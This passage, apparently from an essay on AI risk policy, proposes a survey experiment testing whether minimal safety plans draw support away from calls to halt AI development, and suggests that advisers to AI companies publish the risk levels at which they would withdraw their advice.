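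An experiment could test whether minimal plans reduce support for a halt among officials or voters. Researchers could show some participants a minimal plan, others a proposal for a halt, and others both, and then ask each group whether governments should stop AI development. If people who had read both supported a halt less than people who had read only the proposal, the minimal plan would be drawing support away from a halt. Half of the copies of the minimal plan could begin with its author's estimate of the remaining risk, to test whether a blunt warning removes the effect.

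Researchers who advise AI companies could also set warning signs for themselves, as Stein-Perlman wants companies to do. They could publish the level of risk or the broken promise that would lead them to withdraw their advice and call for a halt. If a company passed that point and its advisers carried on as before, that would be good evidence for the critics' objection.
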